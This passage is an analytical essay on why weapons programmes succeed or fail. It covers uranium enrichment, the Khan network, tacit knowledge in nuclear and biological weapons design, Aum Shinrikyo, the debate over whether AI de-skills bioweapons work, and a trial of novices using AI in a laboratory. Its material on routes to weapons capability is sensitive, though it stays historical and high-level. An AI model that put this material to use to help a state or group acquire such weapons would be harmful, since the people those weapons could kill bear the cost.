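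Laboratories have tried many enrichment processes, but only diffusion and the centrifuge reached industrial scale, according to Energethique's *Les procédés industriels d'enrichissement de l'uranium*, and the centrifuge did so despite its known proliferation risk. A likely reason is that nobody was paying for resistance to proliferation. Electricity companies buy enrichment for its price and reliability. If a safer process makes a bomb less likely in another country, everyone benefits, but the buyer bears any extra cost. Safety alone will therefore not win a process many customers unless governments make up the difference.

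Ubaryon, an Australian firm founded in 2015, is still trying to develop a chemical enrichment process. The idea came from an anomaly its staff noticed during environmental testing, according to World Nuclear News' *Okapi invests in innovative enrichment technology*. If the process succeeds, it will be an example of a bottleneck that an insight could remove, and the insight will have come from people who were not looking for a way to enrich uranium. Investors have put little money into it so far. The mining company Okapi Resources agreed to pay 3.1 million Australian dollars for 19.9 per cent of the firm, which values it at about 16 million. Urenco, the European company that dominates Western centrifuge enrichment, also owns a small stake. Its chief commercial officer, Laurent Odeh, said in World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* that he expects the centrifuge to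 remain the industry's workhorse. Urenco is adding capacity by copying modules it already knows how to build, and a newcomer has to enrich uranium at a lower cost than that.

Like the Japanese developers, Ubaryon advertises its technology's "inherent non-proliferation characteristics". The Australian government nevertheless placed the technology under stricter security in 2018, prohibits publication of the patents and does not currently allow the company to deploy the process in Australia. This doesn't prove the company wrong, because the Australian rules cover enrichment technology as a class, but outsiders can't check the claim. Any process described as proliferation-resistant may also become less so as its developers improve it, if the resistance comes from a limitation of the current method.

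### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was willing to try chemical enrichment for a weapon. In 1994 Amatzia Baram, a historian of Iraq, listed it as one of the country's three main enrichment methods, alongside the centrifuge and electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used. Acamedia, a website that reproduces press summaries from that year, gives Baram's figures for the cost of the whole nuclear programme. Spending rose from $10–25 million a year in the early 1970s to $300 million a year by 1976. After Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor in 1981, it averaged $1.5 billion a year until 1990. The $1.5 billion is about twenty times the average annual budget of the Livermore laser programme, unadjusted for inflation. Estimates of the workforce range from 12,000 to 20,000.

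After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council sent inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to find and dismantle the programme. Iraqi officials buried equipment, moved it in convoys and once seized documents back from the inspectors for six hours, but the inspectors eventually pieced together what they called a technically coherent picture. They found no sign that Iraq had built a weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of their reports by the Federation of American Scientists. The few grams they accounted for were plutonium, which comes from reactor fuel, so Iraq's enrichment work, including the chemical method, had apparently yielded no weapon-usable material. In 1997 the IAEA found no indication that Iraq still had a practical capability to produce any.

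These conclusions concern the programme as a whole, so they don't establish whether chemical enrichment deserved its reputation for proliferation resistance. By Iraq's account the programme stopped in January 1991, when the war began, and no one knows what another five years would have produced. Iraq spent heavily on several methods at once, employed thousands of people and still had no enriched material for a bomb after nearly a decade. But it wanted a bomb, and it tried chemical enrichment despite the method's reputation.

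### Kemp's case against relying on export controls

Gaseous diffusion required enormous plants and a great deal of electricity. Centrifuges do the same work in less space and with much less power, and a country can start with a small plant. These advantages help a secret weapons programme as much as a fuel company.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former adviser to the US State Department, studied how far this had lowered the barrier. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with studies that the American and British governments had once kept secret. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly all states can now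 build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled goods.

Kemp's argument has two parts, the first of which concerns states' ability to build a weapon. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he wrote that the technology needed for a weapon has "remained static", while what states can do for themselves has steadily grown. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could probably match today. Thirteen of the twenty states had no outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

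Export controls work by stopping purchases or making them visible. A state that develops and makes its own centrifuges has much less to buy, and a small centrifuge plant is very hard to detect from outside. Kemp therefore judged that today's controls, had they been in force at the time, would not have stopped the programmes he studied.

On this account, the barrier fell in two stages. Engineers invented a better process, and then, over about two decades, ordinary industrial progress put it within reach of many more countries. The second stage matters for AI because it required no further breakthrough. A tool that raised the general level of engineering in many places could weaken a bottleneck in the same way, even if the method had been known for decades.

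Kemp does not propose abolishing controls. He accepts that they force states to develop the technology alone and lose time solving problems, and that they can keep states from building high-performance machines, as Jenkins stresses. He also thinks that running a research and development programme remains a real difficulty. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at this because of their own politics and bureaucracy, and controls can make such weaknesses worse, but he regards these cases as exceptions.

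Kemp therefore argues that if governments can't rely on denying the means, they have to reduce the demand, through the "cultural, normative, and political organization of the world". Where a state wants the bomb because it feels threatened, others should try to reduce the threat. Where it wants the bomb for prestige, they should make seeking one shameful, which Kemp thinks would require a serious look at the purpose of America's own arsenal. He offers chemical weapons as a precedent, arguing that the few dictators who built them became outcasts and lost power. That precedent is weak, because any deterrent effect came late. Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons in the 1980s and stayed in power until the American invasion of 2003.

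### Montgomery's four stages

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, accepts that nuclear technology spreads but doubts that its spread does much to increase the number of weapons. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he divides the process into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | What limits the spread |
|---|---|---|
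| Diffusion | New users gain access to a technology | Export controls, regulation, monitoring, cyber security, sabotage |
| Adoption | The users put it into production or widespread use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, a weak industrial base, little capacity to absorb new methods |
| Integration | The users alter their existing systems to incorporate it | Complicated existing programmes, poor governance, reliance on foreign parts, weak motive |
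| Stabilisation | Other states act to contain or reverse the spread | Norms, confidence-building, arms control, ways of showing that a programme is civilian |

Montgomery argues that those who gain access to a technology often fail to put it to use, although most public alarm concerns diffusion, the stage when a blueprint or a machine changes hands. A blueprint carries explicit knowledge but not the reasons for the designer's choices, and it assumes suppliers, engineers and factories that the new owner may not have. Even a technology that works may not fit the rest of the programme, because an organisation built around one way of producing material can't easily switch to another.

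The obstacles also interact. For example, sabotage and export controls do the most damage to a programme that can't make its own parts. Other states also usually respond when they find out about a new route to a weapon. Governments tightened nuclear export controls after finding Iraq's programme, and again after exposing the network described below. Montgomery uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's term "quasi-homeostasis" for a system in which such reactions cancel much of each change. He expects new technologies, including AI, to have a small net effect.

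### The Khan network

Montgomery's main example is the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who took centrifuge plans from Urenco in the 1970s and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In the usual account, Khan's network sped up every customer's progress toward a bomb. Montgomery chose it because it looks like the case where diffusion should have worked best.

Kemp's reading is almost the reverse. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistani engineers had intended to build something simpler. Switching to the stolen plans forced them to change the whole enrichment effort and to buy abroad much of what they could not make. Kemp estimates that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for programmes that developed their own simpler machine. Pakistan's programme also suffered from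 rivalry between its uranium and plutonium branches, and from having almost no one to supervise Khan.

The customers inherited these problems and had fewer resources to solve them. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Iran recognised that the machine was poor but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Libya made little progress and may have wanted the programme mainly as something to bargain away.

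The trade also exposed the buyers, because all the programmes used the same parts and an intelligence agency that learned to recognise one order could recognise others. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had the ship stopped. They learned much about the customers by studying the supplier, and knowledge of the machines later helped sabotage Iran's plant with the Stuxnet computer virus. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

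North Korea is the awkward case because it chose a better centrifuge design from the Khan network than the other customers did and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery agrees that this has added to its arsenal, but he points out that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring that test forward by much. His point is about when North Korea first became a nuclear power and doesn't address how many weapons it can now build.

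The comparison of six years with two may also mislead, because states that chose a modest machine may have been better organised, which would have saved them time whatever they built. The figures measure how long it took to finish a centrifuge design, not to obtain a bomb, and Pakistan did obtain one. Despite its slow start, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, according to Jenkins. Borrowed plans may have delayed Iran by years at first but still enabled it to build an enrichment industry.

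Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Montgomery's claim that Khan's customers lost time by copying assumes that they could have done better alone, which is close to Kemp's point about Pakistan. Libya fits less well, because both consider its institutions too weak to have succeeded alone. They mainly disagree about what happens when a state does not copy. In the Khan case, much of the delay came from bad plans and much of the exposure came from purchases. A competent state that designed and made its own machines would avoid most of both.

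The Khan case therefore offers only limited reassurance about AI. If an AI system helped a state work out a process for itself, no blueprint would cross a border, and there would be no supplier for an intelligence agency to infiltrate. The design could also suit the country's own factories from the start. The state would still face the obstacles of adoption and integration, because it would have to build the plant and fit it into a programme, and it would probably still need some materials from abroad. But the controls that Montgomery places at the diffusion stage would have far fewer transfers to block.

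His argument about reactions also has a weakness because reactions can be slow. Decades passed between Khan's theft and the end of the network, and agencies that knew about the Libyan shipments by 2000 let the trade continue for about three more years, partly to learn more. Reactions that take years can cope with a technology that takes years to adopt, but they would cope less well if the time from idea to working plant became much shorter.

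### Why so few states have the bomb

If Kemp is right about ability, many more countries could have nuclear weapons than do. Kemp studied twenty countries that developed centrifuges. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons (today's nine nuclear states and South Africa, which dismantled its weapons), so at least ten of the twenty, including Italy and Sweden, never did. Kemp thinks most of these states were content to have the option, and valued their economic and security ties with countries that opposed proliferation more than they valued a weapon.

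Montgomery agrees that motive is important. He cites the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who asked why so few states have nuclear weapons when the number capable of building them keeps growing. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored the idea of a weapon and went no further. Brazil and Argentina got somewhat further before stopping. Montgomery thinks a lack of clear reasons to continue was a major reason these states stopped, though he concedes that motive is inherently difficult to study.

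It would be a mistake to conclude that technical difficulty therefore matters little. Suppose a state builds a bomb only if the benefit it expects, B, is greater than the technical cost T plus the political cost P, where P includes sanctions, lost allies and the risk of attack:

B > T + P.

If, to use invented values, T falls from 6 to 2 while P rises from 2 to 6, the total stays at 8 and no additional state builds a bomb. If P had stayed at 2, the total would have fallen to 4, and every state with an expected benefit between 4 and 8 would have built one. An observer who only counted nuclear states might miss this and decide that the technology had made no difference.

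Something like this may have happened. Kemp dates the collapse of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly all states have renounced nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, and its membership was nearly universal by 1995, according to Carlson (2022). India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa developed weapons during those years while outside the treaty. The treaty and the decline in difficulty overlap so closely in time that we can't tell from the number of nuclear states how much each contributed.

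Jenkins gives the treaty much of the credit. In 2014 he counted only nine members known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining, and said that all but Iraq and Syria had stopped well short of a weapon, either voluntarily or under persuasion. But he seems to leave out North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Joining may also partly reflect a weak motive to build a weapon, since a government that badly wants one has good reason to stay out.

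The same inequality is less reassuring for terrorist groups. States hold back partly because they have trade, allies and territory to lose. A terrorist group has little of this, so P is small and the inequality depends mostly on T. Kemp's centrifuge histories cover only states and don't imply that a private group could do the same. But if a future process brought enrichment within such a group's reach, the group would lack the restraint that has kept Sweden and Italy from building weapons. States' restraint could also weaken if alliances became less reliable, and technical barriers that had seemed unimportant would then begin to matter again.

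### The programmes missing from the record

All of this evidence comes from programmes that were discovered, and Iraq shows how much can stay hidden. Western intelligence services missed most of its programme before the war, although Israel reportedly knew about the centrifuges and told the United States. In October 1991, with inspectors already in the country, Iraq denied having worked on laser enrichment. Only three years later, after inspectors had followed up on intelligence, did it admit having done so from 1981 to 1987. Details of the centrifuge work emerged after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programmes, left the country in August 1995.

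Few governments ever face inspections like these, which followed a military defeat. Yet the IAEA warned that finding "no indication" of prohibited activity did not show that none existed, according to FAS. The agency might have missed duplicate facilities. If a country has never lost a war or had a senior official defect, there may be almost no public record of its abandoned enrichment research.

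The gaps in the evidence could bias the two arguments in opposite directions. Kemp's sample consists of centrifuge programmes that became known, often through the people who ran them. Small efforts that failed early are the least likely to have left a trace or a director to interview. If there were many, his histories make the centrifuge look easier than it was. Montgomery's claim that illicit trade exposes the buyer rests largely on a network that intelligence agencies penetrated. His evidence would not include a network they missed, so the risk of exposure may look higher than it is.

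The reasons for abandoning chemical enrichment are hard to establish, because companies seldom publish why they drop a process and governments often forbid them to. France and Japan thought the method promising and then chose something else, but the public record doesn't show whether they had reached a physical limit or merely lost patience. The difference matters because better design tools are likely to help only in the second case.

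## Case studies of weapons programmes: skill, scale-up and organisation

Archives seldom show why a weapons programme failed, so sociologists and political scientists have interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union and compared their accounts with the documentary history. They found that programmes with plenty of money and information often fell short because they lacked people with hands-on experience or organised them badly.

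### Whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because so much of the science is public. They argued that if design depends on tacit knowledge, that knowledge disappears when the people who hold it leave no trained successors. After a break of perhaps two generations, a country might have to reinvent much of what its documents left out, even if it had kept them all.

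The early history of Los Alamos supports them, as they explain in the version of the article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, saying that the bomb would be easy to design once the fissile material existed. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to do extra work on the site, but most of it came because the practical tasks were much harder than expected. Los Alamos still took only a small share of the Manhattan Project's money, so a relatively cheap stage can still need thousands of people.

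MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American. They had no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters, so they asked how designers work and not about the features of particular weapons. The designers described relying on "judgment", a feel for what would work and for when to trust a computer model. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee put the number of good American designers in the late 1980s at about fifty, and another at about seventy. One designer had tried and failed to write everything down in a classified textbook. Much of the judgement was also collective, since senior colleagues reviewed every proposal before it went further.

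Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them an interest in claiming that computers cannot replace experience, since that claim supports continued testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted the importance of tacit knowledge, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs as sufficient. Nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly sophisticated weapons, however, so their experience may not apply to simpler ones. Without access to classified records, the interviewers also had to take the designers' word for how much could not be written down.

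The spread of nuclear weapons gives mixed evidence on how much a lack of hands-on skill holds a programme back. The Soviet Union, France and China all built a bomb without much personal contact with an earlier programme, which suggests that a capable state can recreate the skills it lacks. But every later programme appears to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, even though its scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Soviet and British scientists both began by trying to copy an American design and ended up reinventing much of it.

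Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had formal access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, were disappointments. These results do not strongly support MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. They concede that the first tests of all the foreign programmes, which seem to have succeeded, count against any strong version of their argument. They also decline to estimate how long design takes, because nearly every programme was producing its fissile material at the same time and the two delays cannot be separated.

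The moderate claim that survives is that tacit knowledge slows a programme down and gives others more time to notice it. A country that had lost its designers would still know that the weapon works, and could recreate the skills if it were willing to take the time. At least one partial case of uninvention has occurred since. In the early 2000s the American government tried to resume production of a material used in Trident missile warheads, but ran into difficulties and rising costs because specialists had retired. The historian Alex Spelling recalls the episode in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a set of reviews of a book on biological weapons. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) extends the idea from skills to whole weapons complexes, arguing that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as institutions and supply networks break up.

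### Five biological programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, wrote the book under review, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015). In an earlier work, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she had argued that gathering the right information and experts does not guarantee a biological weapon. The book draws on more than a decade of research, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan and interviews with former members of the Soviet and American programmes. It compares those programmes with the smaller efforts of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

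Her clearest example is a transfer inside the Soviet Union, which she describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article for a Georgetown University journal. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not produce the weapon. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. The whole effort lasted five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Both teams served the same government and had every reason to cooperate, so the case is good evidence that documents alone were not enough.

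Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such delays to the way knowledge is spread across individuals, teams and organisational routines. Individuals may not know which of their habits matter. A team that has worked together for years also has knowledge that no single member has, and loses it when the team breaks up. She therefore puts great weight on lasting teams. Recruiting one expert from a successful programme brings only that person's share of the knowledge.

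She also stresses that the stages have to fit together. A biological agent is not yet a weapon, and each later stage needs different specialists and can spoil the results of earlier ones. She thinks most assessments of new technology consider only whether it helps someone design an agent and ignore the later stages. The same objection applies to calculations that treat a chain of stages as separate hurdles, because in a real programme somebody also has to make the product of one stage suit the next.

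The table sets out the main points of her comparison, with some details from the reviewers.

| Programme | Advantages | Organisational problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly three decades of work, full research and testing facilities | Low priority, repeated reorganisation, poor coordination | Working weapons that did not suit the armed forces |
| Soviet Union | More money and staff, a long research tradition | Political interference, scattered sites, faked results | Working weapons, but disappointing for the investment |
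| Iraq | A fairly strong scientific base at the start | Party loyalists replaced scientists, violence | No working weapon |
| South Africa | Freedom from political and military interference | A director who used its resources for personal gain | No mass-casualty weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Ample money, a stable setting | Staff chosen for loyalty, a disruptive move | No working biological weapon |

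Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, admired the book but complained that it never clearly defined success. An army wants a weapon that is predictable and spares its own troops, and a programme can fail that test and still be very dangerous to civilians. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that this was an accident with an agent still under development. She counts a weapon as working if it can cause mass casualties when delivered, a definition the book gave in a footnote. By that standard the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. Hymans is right that the definition matters for the argument, because if two of the five programmes produced weapons of mass destruction, the barriers slowed the best-resourced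 states without stopping them.

Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as the book says. He suggested that its size and fragmentation had shielded its scientists from Moscow's oversight, whereas Iraqi scientists had no such protection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected this, replying that the security service and the Communist Party had representatives in every Soviet facility, and that South Africa's scientists had all the autonomy they wanted and still failed. She credits Soviet successes to a few capable directors and politicians who worked around the system. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any success in a badly organised programme could be attributed to an exceptional manager. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wanted a table showing how all five cases scored on each of her variables.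 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought a table would oversimplify how the variables interact.

### Haste, fear and secrecy

Hymans had reached similar conclusions about nuclear programmes. He wrote that at least half of those launched since 1970 had definitively failed, and that most of the successful ones had taken much longer than expected. To explain this, he argued in *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency* (2012) that the scientists and technicians who do the daily work perform well when they are well motivated, and that rulers who treat them as servants destroy the professional spirit on which the project depends.

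Iraq is his most vivid case. By his account, summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Iraq's nuclear project was making slow progress when Hussein Kamel, a cousin of Saddam Hussein, took it over in 1987. Kamel abruptly dropped the enrichment method the scientists had been working on and switched to centrifuges. To make up the lost time, he bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the project to foreign attention, and set impossible deadlines that frightened the staff. Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he started a crash programme to build a bomb.

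Kamel's decision shows how process innovation can delay a weapons programme. The centrifuge was the better process by almost any measure, but switching to it still set the programme back because the staff had to start learning again. Pakistan had a similar experience with Khan's stolen plans. A new method has to be good enough to make up for the skill a programme loses by adopting it. This loss mainly affects existing programmes, since a newcomer has no earlier process to abandon.

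Fear also makes information less reliable. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that scientists and officials in Iraq and Libya gave their rulers unrealistic accounts of progress, and Soviet biologists often falsified results. A leader who hears only good news cannot tell which problems need attention. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, General Leslie Groves kept politicians informed and maintained funding while Oppenheimer coordinated the scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the American biological weapons programme had nobody in Groves's role and suffered from stop-and-go funding.

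It is hard to tell how much of the failure bad management caused. A ruler is more likely to threaten scientists whose project is already late, so the project's difficulty may have caused some of the bad management. The states that Hymans studied also faced export controls and, in Iraq's case, an air raid on its reactor. Still, the pattern appears in nuclear and biological programmes, and in countries with very different politics.

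Secrecy also slows learning, because a covert programme scatters its sites, restricts conversation between teams and chooses staff for loyalty. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, has no inspectors, but it made the remaining programmes less efficient by forcing them underground. In her Georgetown article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the mere prospect of an inspection or a police raid has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy documents. Export controls add to the difficulty, because a covert buyer has to take parts from whoever will sell them and then make them work together. These imposed bottlenecks work well because they worsen natural ones, namely the job's dependence on stable teams and well-matched equipment.

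### Aum Shinrikyo

No private group has had better conditions for making weapons of mass destruction than Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and it recruited some of Japan's most promising scientists, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. On 20 March 1995, cult members killed 13 people in a chemical attack on the crowded Tokyo subway. Even with real scientific knowledge and a great deal of money, the cult had not produced a true weapon of mass destruction, according to the same source.

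Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) draw a similar lesson in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, which treats the cult as the manager of a complex engineering project. Trained chemists know how to get a result in a laboratory, but scale-up requires people who can run a plant reliably, and a religious leader with no industrial experience is poorly placed to choose or supervise them. Secrecy made matters worse, because the cult lost some of its staff's tacit knowledge when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

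Aum is a single, unusual case, though. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that its resources and settled life made it more like a state than like most terrorist groups. A group on the run would find the work harder, while a better-managed one might have done more damage with the same money. The Tokyo attack killed thirteen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped, but a private organisation had still made a chemical weapon and killed people with it. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) point out in *Aum Shinrikyo*, the main study of its weapons work, that the Tokyo attack was not the cult's first.

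Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, found that Aum's biological programme, the largest known from any private group, continued despite repeated disappointments. Difficulty limited what the cult could do without changing its aims, so it would have been willing to use a better method.

Public claims that such weapons are easy to make may encourage attempts. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simply they could be made. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that the Americans said such things to trick terrorists into wasting their time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would like governments to publicise the difficulties. Montgomery wondered whether it might be wiser to let hostile groups waste their efforts, and recalled that in the late 1970s American officials let Iran import lasers because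 they thought laser enrichment unworkable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another. Iran's later laser experiments support her caution, which also applies to assuming that past failures are permanent.

### The dispute over de-skilling

Since the 1980s people have predicted that each new biological technique would have a "de-skilling" effect, letting untrained people do work that used to require experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Georgetown article argues that the same prediction is now being made about AI and that the historical record is against it. Users who lack training cannot tell when an AI system's advice is wrong. Even perfect instructions are still explicit knowledge, and someone with hands-on experience has to adapt them to a particular laboratory. New tools also bring new problems that need new expertise, a point she made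 about AI in an interview for George Mason University (2024). Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, similarly traces laboratory skill to mentors and to physical and sensory memory.

By contrast, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They make this argument in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025) and in a revised version for the research organisation RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (December 2025). Much of what people call tacit knowledge can, in their view, be put into words, and AI models can provide those words. They conclude that models available in 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They want better tests of models' ability to give such guidance, but think that tests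 alone may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Part of the disagreement comes from how tacit knowledge is defined. MacKenzie and Spinardi defined it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", in a passage quoted by Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. This includes knowledge that could be written down but has not been, as well as knowledge that cannot be. Brent and McKelvey have a strong case about the first kind, because experts leave out of their papers a great deal that their readers already know, and a patient assistant can fill many of those gaps. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit, but says that this is only one kind and that people usually uncover it by working side by side.

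The two sides also rely on different evidence, and neither kind settles the matter. Brent and McKelvey used past cases and conversations with AI models, which can show that a model gives correct guidance but not how often an untrained person would succeed in following it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases show what happened to real teams, but they all predate AI assistants. Stepnogorsk received instructions and also visiting scientists who could answer questions. An AI assistant might have done part of the visitors' job, but it is less clear that it would have shortened the three years of local experiments, which were needed to find out things nobody yet knew.

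Her point about errors will probably weaken as models improve, but her point about hands-on skill does not depend on model accuracy. Several groups have now tested the second point directly by giving beginners an AI assistant and harmless laboratory work. She asks for this sort of evidence, gathered by watching scientists use AI tools in their experiments. But a laboratory trial lasts weeks or months and usually involves people working alone, so it provides little evidence about joining stages or keeping a team together for years.

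### What a new process would leave standing

Nearly all of this research concerns people trying to reproduce or develop known kinds of methods. A new process would change the task, and some of the findings would apply to the new task better than others.

Skill in the old process would lose its value, which could remove a real barrier for a state or group without experienced staff. But nobody would have experience with the new process either. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason to expect that recreating tacit knowledge is easier than creating it the first time, and with a new process somebody has to create it. The first user could not hire a veteran or take reassurance from others' success. An AI system that had invented the process could explain its reasoning to every user at once, which no human inventor can do. But if it had worked only from theory and simulation, it would have no practical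 experience to pass on.

Simulation has misled weapons designers before. During a pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958, designers came to trust their computer models more, especially as older colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the models had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on existing weapons. Computers and models are much better now, and the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed thought that this particular problem had been solved. But a model can be checked only against existing measurements, and a new process falls outside their range. Developing one would therefore still require some experiments, which would take time and risk discovery.

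Better equipment can reduce the need for skill, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as machines take over craftsmen's work. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted and collected the relevant literature and software, but inspectors regarded its lack of skilled personnel as its greatest weakness, and its engineers still had to develop much of the technology themselves. Buying equipment was not enough in 1991, but machines have taken over more of the work since then, so we can't tell from this case whether it would be enough now.

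Fear, flattery and corruption do harm whatever technical process a programme uses. A ruler who punishes bad news will get false reports about a new method as readily as about an old one, and may be easier to deceive about the new one because nobody knows what normal progress looks like. Better technical advice does not make a leader listen to it. However, these problems are a safeguard only against badly governed actors. Many countries run large research projects competently, and for them the barriers Hymans describes are low.

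Whether a simpler process would need a smaller organisation depends on what is simple about it. If it has fewer stages, it needs fewer kinds of specialist and fewer agreements between them. Suppose that a project has n groups and that every group must coordinate with every other. The number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2.

Ten groups can form 45 pairs and five groups can form 10, so halving the number of groups removes more than three-quarters of the possible links. Real groups don't all need to deal with each other, so the reduction would usually be smaller, but coordination still tends to shrink faster than the workforce. A smaller organisation is also easier to hide, so secrecy hampers its work less. One process improvement could therefore weaken several of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's barriers at once, including some that look purely social.

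The centrifuge histories that Kemp collected are the best evidence that this can happen, although even a basic centrifuge required an organised research programme. A process may also be simple to run but hard to set up, so that skill is needed only at the start, or by the equipment maker rather than the operator. A small team also has few people who can take over if an experienced member leaves.

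The historical record may also exaggerate how large an organisation has to be. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that every well-documented nuclear programme since 1945 treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal, and was staffed accordingly. They say they cannot rule out simpler routes in advance. The effort states have spent is an upper limit on the effort required, and the minimum may be much lower.

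Of the biological programmes, only the Soviet one made a long and expensive attempt to exploit a powerful new technique, genetic engineering. For its last twenty years it tried to make weapons from genetically engineered agents and vastly expanded its staff and buildings, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley it never produced such a weapon. She blames the programme's organisation. If she is right, a bad enough institution can waste even a revolutionary method. Montgomery thinks the case proves less, because the programme had so many problems that he wonders how it produced anything useful at all. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what a better-run programme could do with the same technique.

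## Laboratory trials of people working with AI

Several research groups have tested whether an AI assistant makes up for missing laboratory skill by giving the same tasks to people with AI and the internet and to people with only the internet. AI helps beginners a great deal on written problems, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, it made no clear difference to how many people finished.

### The eight-week trial

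Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The models ran without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

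Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for work with dangerous viruses. The organisers supplied objectives and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose the right materials themselves. They could repeat a task as often as time allowed. Before being randomly assigned to groups, everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The team had also publicly registered its main measure of success in advance, so it could not switch to a more flattering one later.

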